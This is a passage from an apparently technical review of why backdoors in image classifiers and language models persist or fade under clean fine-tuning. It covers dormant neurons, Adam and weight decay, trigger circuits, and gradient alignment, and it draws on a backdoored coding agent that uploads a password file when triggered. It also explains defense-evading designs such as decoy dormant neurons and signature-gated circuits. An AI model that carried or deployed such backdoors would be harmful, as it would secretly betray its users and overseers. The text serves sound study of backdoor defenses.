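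As in the linear model, a backdoor can stop working even if its trigger weights are intact, because earlier layers can change what the unit receives and later layers can change how its output affects the prediction. Suppose a classifier picks the highest-scoring class, and the correct class would lead the attacker's class by 4 without the unit. If the unit adds 6 to the attacker's class, that class wins by 2. If clean fine-tuning then makes the model more confident and widens the original lead from 4 to 7, the correct class wins by 1, and the backdoor no longer changes the prediction even though the unit is intact. Later training that narrows the lead enough would bring the backdoor back. The dormant-unit explanation is therefore compatible with some erosion of the backdoor, and with the backdoors that fade and return.

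### The evidence from image and speech networks

The argument comes from *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which reproduced three backdoors. A pair of sunglasses made a face recognizer identify the wearer as a chosen person, a noise pattern made a speech recognizer label each spoken digit as the next one up, and a Post-it note made a detector misclassify traffic signs. In the last convolutional layer of the face network, some neurons were active on triggered images and inactive on clean ones.

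This suggested a defense in which the defender runs clean data through the network, ranks the neurons in that layer by average activation, and deletes them, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops. The first deletions have no effect, since those neurons respond to neither clean nor backdoored inputs. The backdoor then fails rather suddenly, once 68% to 82% of the neurons are gone, and clean accuracy falls later. When Liu and colleagues stopped deleting neurons, after clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

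Deletion shows that the backdoors needed neurons that were dormant on clean data, but not whether dormancy protects a backdoor from fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' results allow a partial test of that, because they also designed an attack to evade their defense. The attacker deletes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restores the deleted neurons as decoys, with lower biases to keep them dormant. Clean and triggered inputs then activate the same neurons, so if dormancy is protective, clean fine-tuning should erode this backdoor more than the ordinary one.

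| Network | Ordinary backdoor, before and after fine-tuning | Backdoor in shared neurons, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign network behaved as predicted. In the speech network, the backdoor in shared neurons survived slightly better. The face network, whose dormant neurons Liu and colleagues had plotted, lost both backdoors completely. One likely reason is that they ranked neurons by average activation. A neuron with a low average can still fire on some clean inputs, and a single such input is enough to give it a gradient.

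Later work on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) put eight backdoors into the same architecture and fine-tuned each model on a clean sample of 5% of the training data. The average attack success rate fell from 97% to 35%, but results varied widely. The rate fell from 95% to 1.5% for a backdoor triggered by a small patch, but only from 99.9% to 96% for one triggered by a faint pattern over the whole image. Fine-Pruning, which deletes the quiet neurons before fine-tuning, left a higher average success rate (55%) than fine-tuning alone. If these backdoors had depended on quiet neurons, deleting those neurons should have helped, though the result also depends on how many the defender deletes.

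Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested an even more isolated backdoor, which an attacker installs by editing the weights of a single neuron in each layer except the last. Plain fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 100% to 10%, about chance level for ten classes, but two other fine-tuning defenses, which train against artificial triggers or perturbations, left it at 100%. The researchers also measured how much each of 512 neurons changes its output when the trigger appears, and found some neurons in backdoored models that are far more sensitive than any in a clean model. This shows that sensitivity to the trigger is concentrated in certain neurons, but not that those neurons are dormant on clean data, since a neuron whose output rises from 2 to 10 is already active without the trigger.

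Lin and colleagues found that neurons in backdoored models had larger gradient norms (the overall size of the gradient for a neuron's weights) than neurons in a clean one, which seems to directly contradict dormancy. However, they measured the norms over an epoch of unlearning, which trains the model to raise its loss on clean data. The first unlearning step uses the fine-tuning gradient with its sign reversed, but later steps compute gradients on damaged models that fine-tuning never produces. The larger norms may also partly reflect larger activations, which peaked at 1.71 in the backdoored model and 0.57 in the clean one. And a norm doesn't measure direction, so it can't show whether the updates would weaken the backdoor.

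Their activation measurements are better evidence, because they come from the backdoored model before any unlearning. Neurons that responded strongly to the trigger also tended to respond somewhat more strongly to clean images, so at least some of the neurons involved were not dormant. The dormancy explanation has still remained popular. *BAN* (2024), for example, uses it to explain why ordinary fine-tuning fails, and proposes adding noise to the neurons to activate the backdoor.

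### Networks built to have no gradient

An attacker who designs the network can make the gradient exactly zero. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that any network can be turned into one that computes the same function and has zero gradient for every loss on its outputs. The construction puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If each copy outputs 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

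v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

Changing one weight inside one copy can change only that copy's output, and the other two copies still form a majority. Moving the final unit's threshold anywhere between 0 and 3 also changes nothing, because the copies always agree and their sum is either 0 or 3. Every partial derivative is therefore zero, so gradient descent never changes the parameters.

The construction depends on the hard threshold. If the final unit averaged the three outputs instead, each copy would get a third of the original gradient and would learn. The frozen network would also be easy to notice, since fine-tuning it on any task would not change the loss.

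Goldwasser and colleagues' main backdoor comes closer to a practical attack, because only the backdoor is frozen and the classifier can still learn. A second circuit runs beside the classifier and checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If it does, the circuit overrides the classifier's output. On every other input, the circuit's last unit stays below its threshold, so if that unit is a ReLU or a hard threshold, the weights inside the circuit get no gradient. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find an input that activates the circuit, so it stays inactive whatever clean data the defender uses.

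A backdoor can also be built into a network's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares three backdoors in a classifier of German traffic signs as it is fine-tuned on Belgian ones. The backdoor from poisoned data weakened slowly, and the one an attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after one epoch. The one built into the architecture remained effective after many epochs, presumably because fine-tuning changes the weights but not the architecture.

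These constructions prove that dormancy can protect a backdoor. They are much weaker evidence about backdoors learned from poisoned examples, because training on those examples doesn't require any unit's activation on clean data to be exactly zero.

### Smooth units and the Adam optimizer

Exact zeros are rare in current language models, partly because their units are smooth. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, describe the usual design, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its input, g and r, after passing g through a smooth function, often SiLU:

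h = SiLU(g) · r, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

For strongly negative g, SiLU is close to zero but not exactly zero. At g = −5 its value is about −0.033 and its slope about −0.027, and at g = −10 both are around −0.0004. The slope is zero only near g = −1.28, where the value is −0.28. An input generally gives such a unit no gradient only if g and r are both exactly zero. Attention heads don't switch off either, because a head's attention weights over the tokens always add up to 1.

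Under plain gradient descent this would hardly matter, since a gradient a million times smaller moves a weight a million times less. But developers mostly fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient separately for each weight:

Δw = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a longer running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays constant, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Their ratio is then ±1, so the weight moves by about the learning rate η at every step. The table gives the total movement over 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

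| Steady gradient | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0000006 | 0.06 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000000006 | 0.03 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000000000006 | 0.0006 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many language models begin training with weights spread about 0.02 around zero, so 0.06 is a large change. Real gradients are noisy, and if the sign is random at each step, the moves mostly cancel, leaving a typical drift of about 0.001. That drift is still about the same for a gradient of 10⁻⁵ as for a gradient of 1.

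Adam also magnifies the effect of rare gradients. With the usual settings, m averages over roughly 10 steps and v over 1,000. If a unit gets no gradient for a long time and then one clean input activates it, that one gradient moves each affected weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total, because it barely raises v, whose square root Adam divides by. The gradient's size makes almost no difference, provided it is well above ε.

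So Adam can change a nearly dormant unit's weights much more than the original argument suggests, although an exactly dormant unit still gets no gradient update. Whether these changes weaken the backdoor depends on how the gradient on clean data aligns with the gradient of the backdoor behavior.

### Weight decay

Weight decay, which eroded the trigger coefficient in the linear model, also shrinks dormant weights. In AdamW, the most common version of Adam with decay, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. After 3,000 steps, a dormant weight therefore keeps (1 − ηλ)³⁰⁰⁰ of its size. It loses 0.06% with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay strength of 0.01, and 26% with the linear model's values of 10⁻³ and 0.1.

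The effect on a backdoor can be larger, because its signal passes through several weights in a row. In a gated unit it passes through three sets of weights: those that form g, those that form r, and the outgoing ones. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the unit's contribution shrinks to about 0.74³, or 41%, of its original size.

A unit's threshold can make weight decay's effect on the backdoor abrupt. Developers often exempt biases from decay. In the earlier ReLU unit, the two weights of 1 would then fall to 0.74 while the bias stayed at −1.5, so the sum on a triggered input would be 1.48 − 1.5 = −0.02. The unit would output zero even on the trigger, and the backdoor would be gone without any gradient having reached the unit. With the milder settings, the sum would fall only from 0.5 to 0.499.

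The effect of weight decay also depends on where it enters the calculation. In the older method, the developer adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, and Adam rescales the penalty's gradient as it does any other. With a decay of 0.01, a dormant weight of 0.05 has a small but steady gradient of 0.0005, so it initially moves toward zero by the full learning rate at each step. After 3,000 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵, it has lost more than 80% of its size, compared with 0.06% under AdamW, so whether a dormant backdoor survives could depend on which method the developer uses.

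### Embeddings of absent tokens

In an ordinary language model, the nearest thing to a completely dormant unit is the input embedding of a token that never appears in the clean data. An embedding is a list of numbers that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary and looks up when it reads that token. If the token never appears, its embedding is never looked up and gets exactly zero gradient, so only weight decay changes it during fine-tuning.

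This helps an attacker only if the trigger contains rare tokens. A phrase like the coding agent's TEST MODE consists of common words, each of which can appear in clean data without the trigger. Even with a rare token, fine-tuning can still change all the later weights that process its embedding.

Some models also use the same table for output, which removes the protection. To predict the next token, the model compares its final activation vector, k, with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to give each a probability. For a token i that isn't the correct answer, the gradient for its embedding is pᵢ k, where pᵢ is the token's probability. This is never exactly zero, so every position in the clean text makes the absent token slightly less likely as an output by changing the same embedding that the model uses to read the trigger. Adam largely compensates for the small size of these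 gradients. If the components of k are around 1 and its direction is steady, a probability of one in a million moves the embedding at nearly the full learning rate, and one in a billion moves it at about 9% of that rate.

### Do triggers have circuits of their own?

The dormancy argument assumes that a trigger has components that ordinary inputs don't use. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, examined this assumption in three 2026 papers on Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless triggers planted during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another sequence switches them to German.

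In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which copies one component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. To find trigger heads, they ran the model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of the French or German continuation. To find ordinary language heads, they did the same without a trigger, comparing texts that began in English with texts that began in the other language.

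The two lists of ten heads had three to six heads in common. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, where chance would give less than 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language machinery. They checked this by switching off the shared heads, with less uniform results. This disrupted German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because French is close to a default language for them.

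For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, so the overlap is in the part of the network that produces the language. The model recognizes the trigger much earlier, within the first quarter of its layers, so recognition could still have its own components even if production doesn't.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through that model in more detail. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 first gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for only 20–25%. Scrambling the nine tokens removes the signal, but most rearrangements of the three whole words work nearly as well as the original order. So the model appears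 to recognize the words separately and add up the results, which doesn't look much like a single unit with a sharp threshold.

The signal then travels through the middle layers in a form that standard tools don't detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell French from English. In layers 17 to 26 the probes classified triggered text as English, even though corrupting the last position at any layer prevented the switch to French. The feed-forward block of the last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect. The model uses the same block for ordinary French, but the researchers patched the whole block at once, so the trigger and ordinary French could still depend on different units within it.

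Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, but they note that this direction is well defined only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, there is no stable French direction to compare it with. They therefore base their account on the corruption and patching experiments, which show that the signal is present and matters but do not establish its geometry.

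### Separate directions, shared weights

Even if the trigger signal were truly orthogonal to clean activations, the weights it uses would not have to be dormant, because orthogonality here describes directions in the activations, while fine-tuning changes weights. Suppose a unit computes w·s from an activation s, the clean activation is c = (2, 1), and the trigger signal is t = (1, −2), which is orthogonal to c. The gradient for w on clean data is proportional to c, so a plain gradient step changes both weights. The response to t stays the same because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so the backdoor signal survives even though neither weight is dormant.

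This is the linear trigger model with the axes rotated. The backdoor is protected only if the signal is at right angles to every clean activation, but Kulumba and colleagues compared the signal with a single direction. Activations in this model have 4,096 components, and a few thousand varied tokens of clean text could easily span all 4,096 dimensions. Adam also removes the protection, because its first step moves both weights by η even though one gradient is twice the other, which changes the response to t by η.

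*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found directions that do seem specific to the trigger. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features fired on almost all triggered prompts and almost never on translation requests or ordinary text. Removing a selected group of features from the main activation stream at layer 15 reduced French output after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and a similar intervention reduced German from 92% to 0%. Other features, in attention and feed-forward outputs, detected the trigger just as well, but removing them had almost no effect.

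A trigger can thus have nearly private directions in the activations even though the heads and layers that process it also process ordinary language. These directions aren't quite dormant units, however. In the strongest French result, the autoencoder was so sparse that only about one feature was active per token, so nearly every feature would be zero on nearly every clean input. The model's own activations can still have a small component along the trigger's direction, and under Adam that may be enough to move the weights that read it.

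All three papers study triggers that switch languages, and none tests how clean fine-tuning affects them. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in the same way.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that some other backdoors depend on very few neurons. In the backdoors they studied, a trigger makes a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They searched for inputs that act like the trigger, identified the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, and deleted those neurons, about 0.1% of the total in each of six open models. This cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, and the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

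This is the best evidence from language models for a compact trigger circuit, but like the deletion experiments of 2018, it doesn't show that the circuit is inactive on clean inputs. A neuron can be necessary for the backdoor and matter little for ordinary tasks, yet still be active on clean inputs. Fine-tuning would then change its weights, and whether the backdoor survived would depend on the direction of the change.

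## Gradients that miss, erode or strengthen the backdoor

Clean fine-tuning reduces the clean loss, L_cl. The backdoor has a separate loss, L_bd, which is the negative log probability that the model gives the backdoor behavior on a triggered input, averaged over such inputs. A strong backdoor therefore has a low L_bd.

### The first-order rule

Let G_cl and G_bd be the gradients of the two losses at the current weights θ. One clean step changes the weights by −η G_cl. For a small step, the change in a smooth function is roughly the inner product of its gradient and the step. (To get the inner product of two lists, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results.) This gives

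L_bd(θ − η G_cl) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η G_bd · G_cl

Zhan and colleagues use this rule to analyze their coding agent. As an example, the table shows one step for each of three clean gradients, using a model with two weights, a backdoor loss of 0.5, a backdoor gradient of (3, 4) and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Clean gradient | Inner product | New backdoor loss | Probability of the backdoor behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
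| (4, −3) | 0 | 0.5 | 61%, as before |
| (−2, −1) | −10 | 0.6 | 55% |
| (2, 1) | 10 | 0.4 | 67% |

When the inner product is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and the clean gradient misses the backdoor, even though both weights change, by 0.04 and 0.03, so neither is dormant. When the inner product is negative, clean training erodes the backdoor, and when it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though no example contains the trigger.

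The rule is approximate because it ignores the curvature of the backdoor loss. A well-trained backdoor is near a minimum of its loss, where G_bd is close to zero and moving in almost any direction increases the loss. Suppose a step at right angles to G_bd raises the loss by 0.00001 through curvature alone. A hundred such steps in the same direction go 100 times as far and raise the loss by 10,000 times as much, or 0.1. Orthogonal gradients therefore protect a backdoor only while the weights stay fairly close to where they started.

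The rule also assumes plain gradient descent. If the backdoor gradient is (1, −3) and the clean gradient is (10, 1), the inner product is 7 and a plain gradient step strengthens the backdoor. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, as if the clean gradient were (1, 1). The inner product is then −2, so the same data erode the backdoor.

### Why exact orthogonality is unlikely

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues give the most explicit version of the orthogonality explanation in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They treat poisoned training as learning the backdoor first and then the clean task. They assume that the total weight change during the clean stage is orthogonal to the gradient of the model's output on every triggered input. If the network is close to linear in its weights, the change in each triggered output is the inner product of those two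 vectors, which is zero, so the backdoor survives intact. The proof is correct for a linearized network, but the assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion.

The assumption is hard to satisfy because a triggered input is mostly ordinary content. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyze how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. For a small step on a clean input x with correct output y, the effect on a triggered input x′ is

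Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The left side is the change in the log-probability of every possible output on x′. G(x, y) is the model's error on the clean example, which is the probability it gave each output, minus 1 for the correct one. The kernel K(x′, x) measures how similarly the model's raw output scores on the two inputs depend on the weights. Its entries are inner products between the gradients of those scores on x′ and on x. A(x′) converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

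In the linear trigger model from earlier, the clean input is (1, 0) and the triggered one is (1, 1). The kernel between them is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, the same as between the clean input and itself, so training on the clean input raises both outputs equally. For the coding agent, the trigger is one short comment in a context that can run to 32,768 tokens. The kernel would be zero only if all the shared text had no effect on how the model answers, or if its effects canceled exactly and kept canceling as the weights changed. A trigger can still change the model's activations a great deal, which makes the kernel smaller than the shared text suggests.

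Clean data can weaken a malicious output without containing it. Suppose that on a clean script the model gives a 60% probability to running it, 40% to opening it in an editor and almost none to uploading the password file. The training example runs the script, so the errors are −0.4, 0.4 and 0. If the kernel passes a tenth of this on to the triggered input, the score for running the script rises by 0.04 there and the score for uploading stays the same. If uploading had a probability of 99% on the triggered input and running had 1%, uploading falls only to 98.96%. Its score lead over running falls from 4.60 to 4.56, and about 115 such steps would eliminate that lead.

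The change on the triggered input is also zero if the error G is zero, meaning that the model already predicts the clean data perfectly. This resembles weight conservation, but the Bayesian account requires the backdoored and benign hypotheses to agree on the clean data, which they can do while both are wrong. The odds then stay fixed, but the errors still produce gradients that can change the triggered output through the kernel.

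The formula describes one step, and whether it is useful over thousands of steps depends on how much the kernel changes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found the kernel relatively stable in a network that classifies handwritten digits. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed a weaker result for language models, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same during fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a kernel when an explicit penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) found kernel-like behavior on many of 14 language tasks when the input included a meaningful prompt, but its theory covers only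 the early stage of training with Adam. So the kernel is a reasonable guide to the direction of early changes, but a poor basis for predicting an attack success rate after 3,000 updates.

### Angles in image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the average clean gradient and the average backdoor gradient for 13 kinds of backdoor in a standard image classifier. After 100 epochs of training on clean and poisoned images together, the angles ranged from 43 to 79 degrees. They count about 70 degrees as orthogonal for a deep network, which is generous because two random directions in the space of the classifier's roughly 11 million weights are almost always within a tenth of a degree of 90. The share of the clean gradient's length that lies along the backdoor gradient is 19% at 79 degrees and 73% at 43 degrees.

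All of these angles are below 90 degrees, so the inner products are positive. By the first-order rule, a clean step should slightly strengthen these backdoors. In an experiment consistent with this prediction, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. The network learned a lot in the second stage, with accuracy on clean images rising from 73% to 91%, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The angle was 71 degrees after the first stage and 73 after the second, so the backdoor survived without orthogonal gradients.

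The backdoors furthest from orthogonal were often the hardest to remove, the reverse of what the orthogonality explanation predicts. After Fine-Pruning, the backdoor at 43 degrees still worked on 91% of triggered images, and the one at 79 degrees on 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor with a smaller angle shares more of its neurons with the clean task, which makes it harder to isolate. Another possible reason, based on the first-order rule, is that clean training reinforces such a backdoor more. But the pattern has clear exceptions, since a backdoor at 62 degrees fell to 0.6% while one at 72 degrees stayed at 79%. Because this defense deletes neurons as well as training the network, it doesn't test either explanation in isolation.

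### Strength and compatibility in the coding agent

Zhan and colleagues tested the first-order rule more directly on three Qwen coding models, each running inside SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit files and execute commands. They split 9,094 recorded agent sessions into sets for inserting the backdoor, testing it and clean fine-tuning, with no software issue appearing in more than one set. Clean fine-tuning used 5,000 sessions in which an agent had solved its issue, and its 3,000 updates, on eight sessions each, made nearly five passes through them. In each test, the model continued a triggered session once, always with the most probable token. The test counted as a success only if the model issued a real command that uploaded the right file to the right address, not if it merely mentioned the upload in text.

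They define two properties of the backdoored model before clean fine-tuning. Backdoor strength is

S = −log(L_bd + ε)

where ε is a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. Gradient compatibility is

C = G_bd · G_cl / ‖G_bd‖

where ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. This is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. In the two-weight example, the backdoor gradient has length 5, so the compatibilities are 0, −2 and 2.

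| Model | Strength | Compatibility | Success before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

All three compatibilities are negative, so these ordinary backdoors were opposed to clean training, not orthogonal to it. They eroded, as the rule predicts. The model with the least negative compatibility kept more of its backdoor than the others did. But three models of different sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the 7B model also had the strongest backdoor.

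The numbers don't show how far the gradients were from a right angle, because C depends on the length of the clean gradient. If that length were 1, a compatibility of −0.079 would mean an angle of about 95 degrees. Even a 5-degree deviation can matter if it recurs over thousands of steps. Zhan and colleagues computed these compatibilities on a separate set of clean sessions, not the 5,000 used for fine-tuning, so the values describe the developer's gradients only as far as the two sets are alike.

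Because the inner product is symmetric, a negative compatibility also means that moving the weights in the direction that weakens the backdoor lowers the clean loss slightly. So clean data favor a weaker backdoor, at least locally, which in Bayesian terms is a leak.

We might expect the backdoor and clean gradients to oppose each other because poisoned training ends in a compromise between the two tasks. Suppose one weight u affects both, with a backdoor loss of ½(u − 5)² and a clean loss of ½(u − 1)². Training on both settles at u = 3, where the gradients are −2 and 2 and cancel. Clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor loss, so u moves to 1. This can't be the full explanation, because the image classifiers also trained on both kinds of data but ended with positively aligned gradients, so they can't have been at such a balance point.

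Inserting the backdoor also changed how the models behaved without the trigger. The original 30B model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks, and the backdoored version solved 20. For that model, at least, fine-tuning on clean data had plenty to correct.

### What strength measures

If the backdoor output's score exceeds that of all the alternatives combined by m, its loss is log(1 + e^−m). When m is large, this loss is close to e^−m, so the strength S is approximately m. A strength of 10.9 means a lead of about 10.9 and a loss of about 0.00002.

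When the model always picks the most probable token, the backdoor can fail only if its loss rises to at least 0.69, about 37,000 times the starting value. Below that loss, the upload command's total probability is above one half, so each token's probability is too, and the model produces the whole command. (The strengths are averages over triggered examples, and the backdoor may start out weaker on some test inputs.) A straight-line approximation of the loss at the starting point cannot describe a rise that large.

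The lead, m, is easier to work with. To first order, one clean step changes it by η ‖∇m‖ C, where ‖∇m‖ is the length of the gradient of m. Strength is therefore roughly how far the lead must fall before the backdoor fails, and compatibility helps determine how fast clean training reduces it. If the lead shrinks by 0.004 per update, a lead of 10.9 disappears after about 2,700 updates, while a lead of 14 outlasts all 3,000. With the smaller lead, the attack success rate could stay at 100% for most of the run and collapse near the end.

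Zhan and colleagues tested whether strength predicts survival by comparing variants of one backdoored model with compatibilities between −0.009 and 0.008. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for the strongest. They also compared variants within two groups of similar strength, one from 12.8 to 13.0 and the other from 14.5 to 14.8. In both groups, the success rate generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

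The strength comparison is also evidence that orthogonality isn't a sufficient explanation. All its variants had a compatibility close to zero, so the clean gradient started out almost orthogonal to the backdoor, yet the weakest variants lost most of their backdoor. Their backdoors did work at the start. The lowest strength in the set of variants was 2.25, which means an average loss of at most 0.105. At most 15% of the triggered inputs in that average could have had a loss above 0.69, so the model would have produced the upload command on at least 85% of them. Either curvature eroded the backdoor or the compatibility became negative during training.

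Zhan and colleagues state two limits on these results. First, the rule is a local, first-order approximation. Gradient directions and curvature can change over later updates, so the rule doesn't predict the full course of training or the effects of reinforcement learning. Second, strength and compatibility depend on the same weights, so the comparisons separate them only approximately and don't establish the independent causal effect of each.

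The comparisons also used an earlier division of the data, in which the sets partly overlapped. With that division, the ordinary backdoor kept a success rate of 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The insertion set shared only two complete sessions with the clean fine-tuning set, and the test set shared none with it. The division of the data therefore made a larger difference than model size, for reasons that are still unclear. The range from 23% to 95% shows that strength matters, but it can't be used to predict the results of the main experiment.

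### Where the erosion stops

The coding agent's attack success rate fluctuated as it fell during supervised fine-tuning, and the fall slowed greatly at the end. Zhan and colleagues continued training the 7B model on the same 5,000 sessions for another 3,100 updates, and the rate fell only from 20% to 17%. Starting near the end of that run, they trained one copy further on the same sessions, and its rate stayed at 16% for 800 updates. They trained another copy on 4,871 sessions the model had not seen, and its rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

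The kernel formula offers an explanation. As the model learns the original sessions, its errors on them shrink, and so does the clean gradient, whatever its direction. New sessions bring new errors, and training on them starts to change the triggered outputs again. But the new sessions, unlike the original ones, recorded agents that had failed to solve their issue, and that continuation was nearly four times as long, so Zhan and colleagues don't attribute the difference to new data alone.

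Reinforcement learning barely changed the backdoor, which may be mainly because the updates were few and small. There were 150 of them, at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the rate in supervised fine-tuning, so even gradients that strongly opposed the backdoor might have done little damage. The 7B model did learn something useful in this stage, going from 20 to 27 solved tasks out of 300, but nobody measured the backdoor's compatibility with the reinforcement-learning gradient.

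### A bound on the backdoor loss

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tries to cover the whole of fine-tuning with one inequality. If fine-tuning changes the weights by δθ, the paper states that

L_bd(θ + δθ) ≤ L_bd(θ) + (β/2) Δ² − υ Δ G cos φ

Here Δ is an upper limit on the length of δθ, G is an upper limit on the length of the gradients, and φ is the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients. These gradients are with respect to the final layer's token embeddings (the activations that the last layer computes for each token), and the positive constant υ converts them into gradients with respect to the weights. The constant β limits the curvature.

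The last term is the first-order rule, and the middle term allows for curvature. With β = 2, υG = 1 and a cosine of 0.2, the upper bound on the change in loss is Δ² − 0.2Δ. For Δ = 0.1 this is −0.01, so the backdoor must get stronger. For Δ = 1 it is 0.8, and the backdoor may or may not survive, because a positive upper bound doesn't imply that the loss rises.

The proof relies on strong assumptions that the clean loss does not rise during fine-tuning, that the gradients stay bounded, and that the network uses linear or softmax activations, which excludes the ReLU and SiLU units of most real models. The paper describes β as a limit on how fast the losses change, but deriving the Δ² term requires a limit on how fast their gradients change. The proof also treats all of fine-tuning as a single step along the clean gradient.

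The last term has a more serious problem, because the proof uses the upper limit G instead of the backdoor gradient's actual length. For angles below 90 degrees, this makes the bound too low. A well-trained backdoor has a gradient close to zero, so with the correct length the last term almost vanishes, leaving only the curvature term. The guarantee is therefore weakest for strong backdoors, even though it seems to protect them best.

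The paper's own measurements show that a backdoor can weaken even when the cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients is positive. A model with half a billion parameters learned to refuse to answer whenever a movie review contained a sequence of rare tokens. The cosine was 0.20, which means the gradients partially agreed, although the paper interprets it as a conflict between the two tasks. The first-order rule would therefore predict a slightly stronger backdoor, but clean fine-tuning on movie reviews reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. The angle at the embeddings may differ from the angle in the weights, it may have changed during training, or the weights may have moved far enough for curvature to dominate, and one cosine isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

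### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

In the German experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean data strengthened a backdoor while poisoned examples were still in the training set. They found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The resulting model classified other patched digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labeled images of the same digits, the rate rose to 60.5%.

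Alternating clean and poisoned steps can strengthen a backdoor even if every clean step, taken by itself, weakens it. Suppose a linear model outputs w + v on a poisoned example and w on a clean one, where v is the trigger coefficient and the targets are 1 and 0. Training on poisoned examples alone, starting from zero, ends at w = v = 0.5. A clean step then lowers w, say to 0.4, and the output on poisoned inputs falls from 1 to 0.9, so by the first-order rule this step eroded the backdoor. The next poisoned step corrects the error by raising both w and v. Repeating the cycle leads to w = 0 and v = 1. On a new task where only v carries over, the trigger has twice the effect it would have had after training on poisoned examples alone.

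Later clean fine-tuning goes through only half of this cycle. It lowers w, and no poisoned example follows to raise v.

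## How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor only if it moves the weights far enough in a direction that weakens the backdoor. The small-movement explanation is that fine-tuning usually stops before moving them that far.

One reason is that a backdoored model normally does well on clean data from the start, so its errors are small. If it gives the right answer a probability of 99% rather than 50%, the gradient is fifty times smaller, other things being equal, and so is each step of plain gradient descent.

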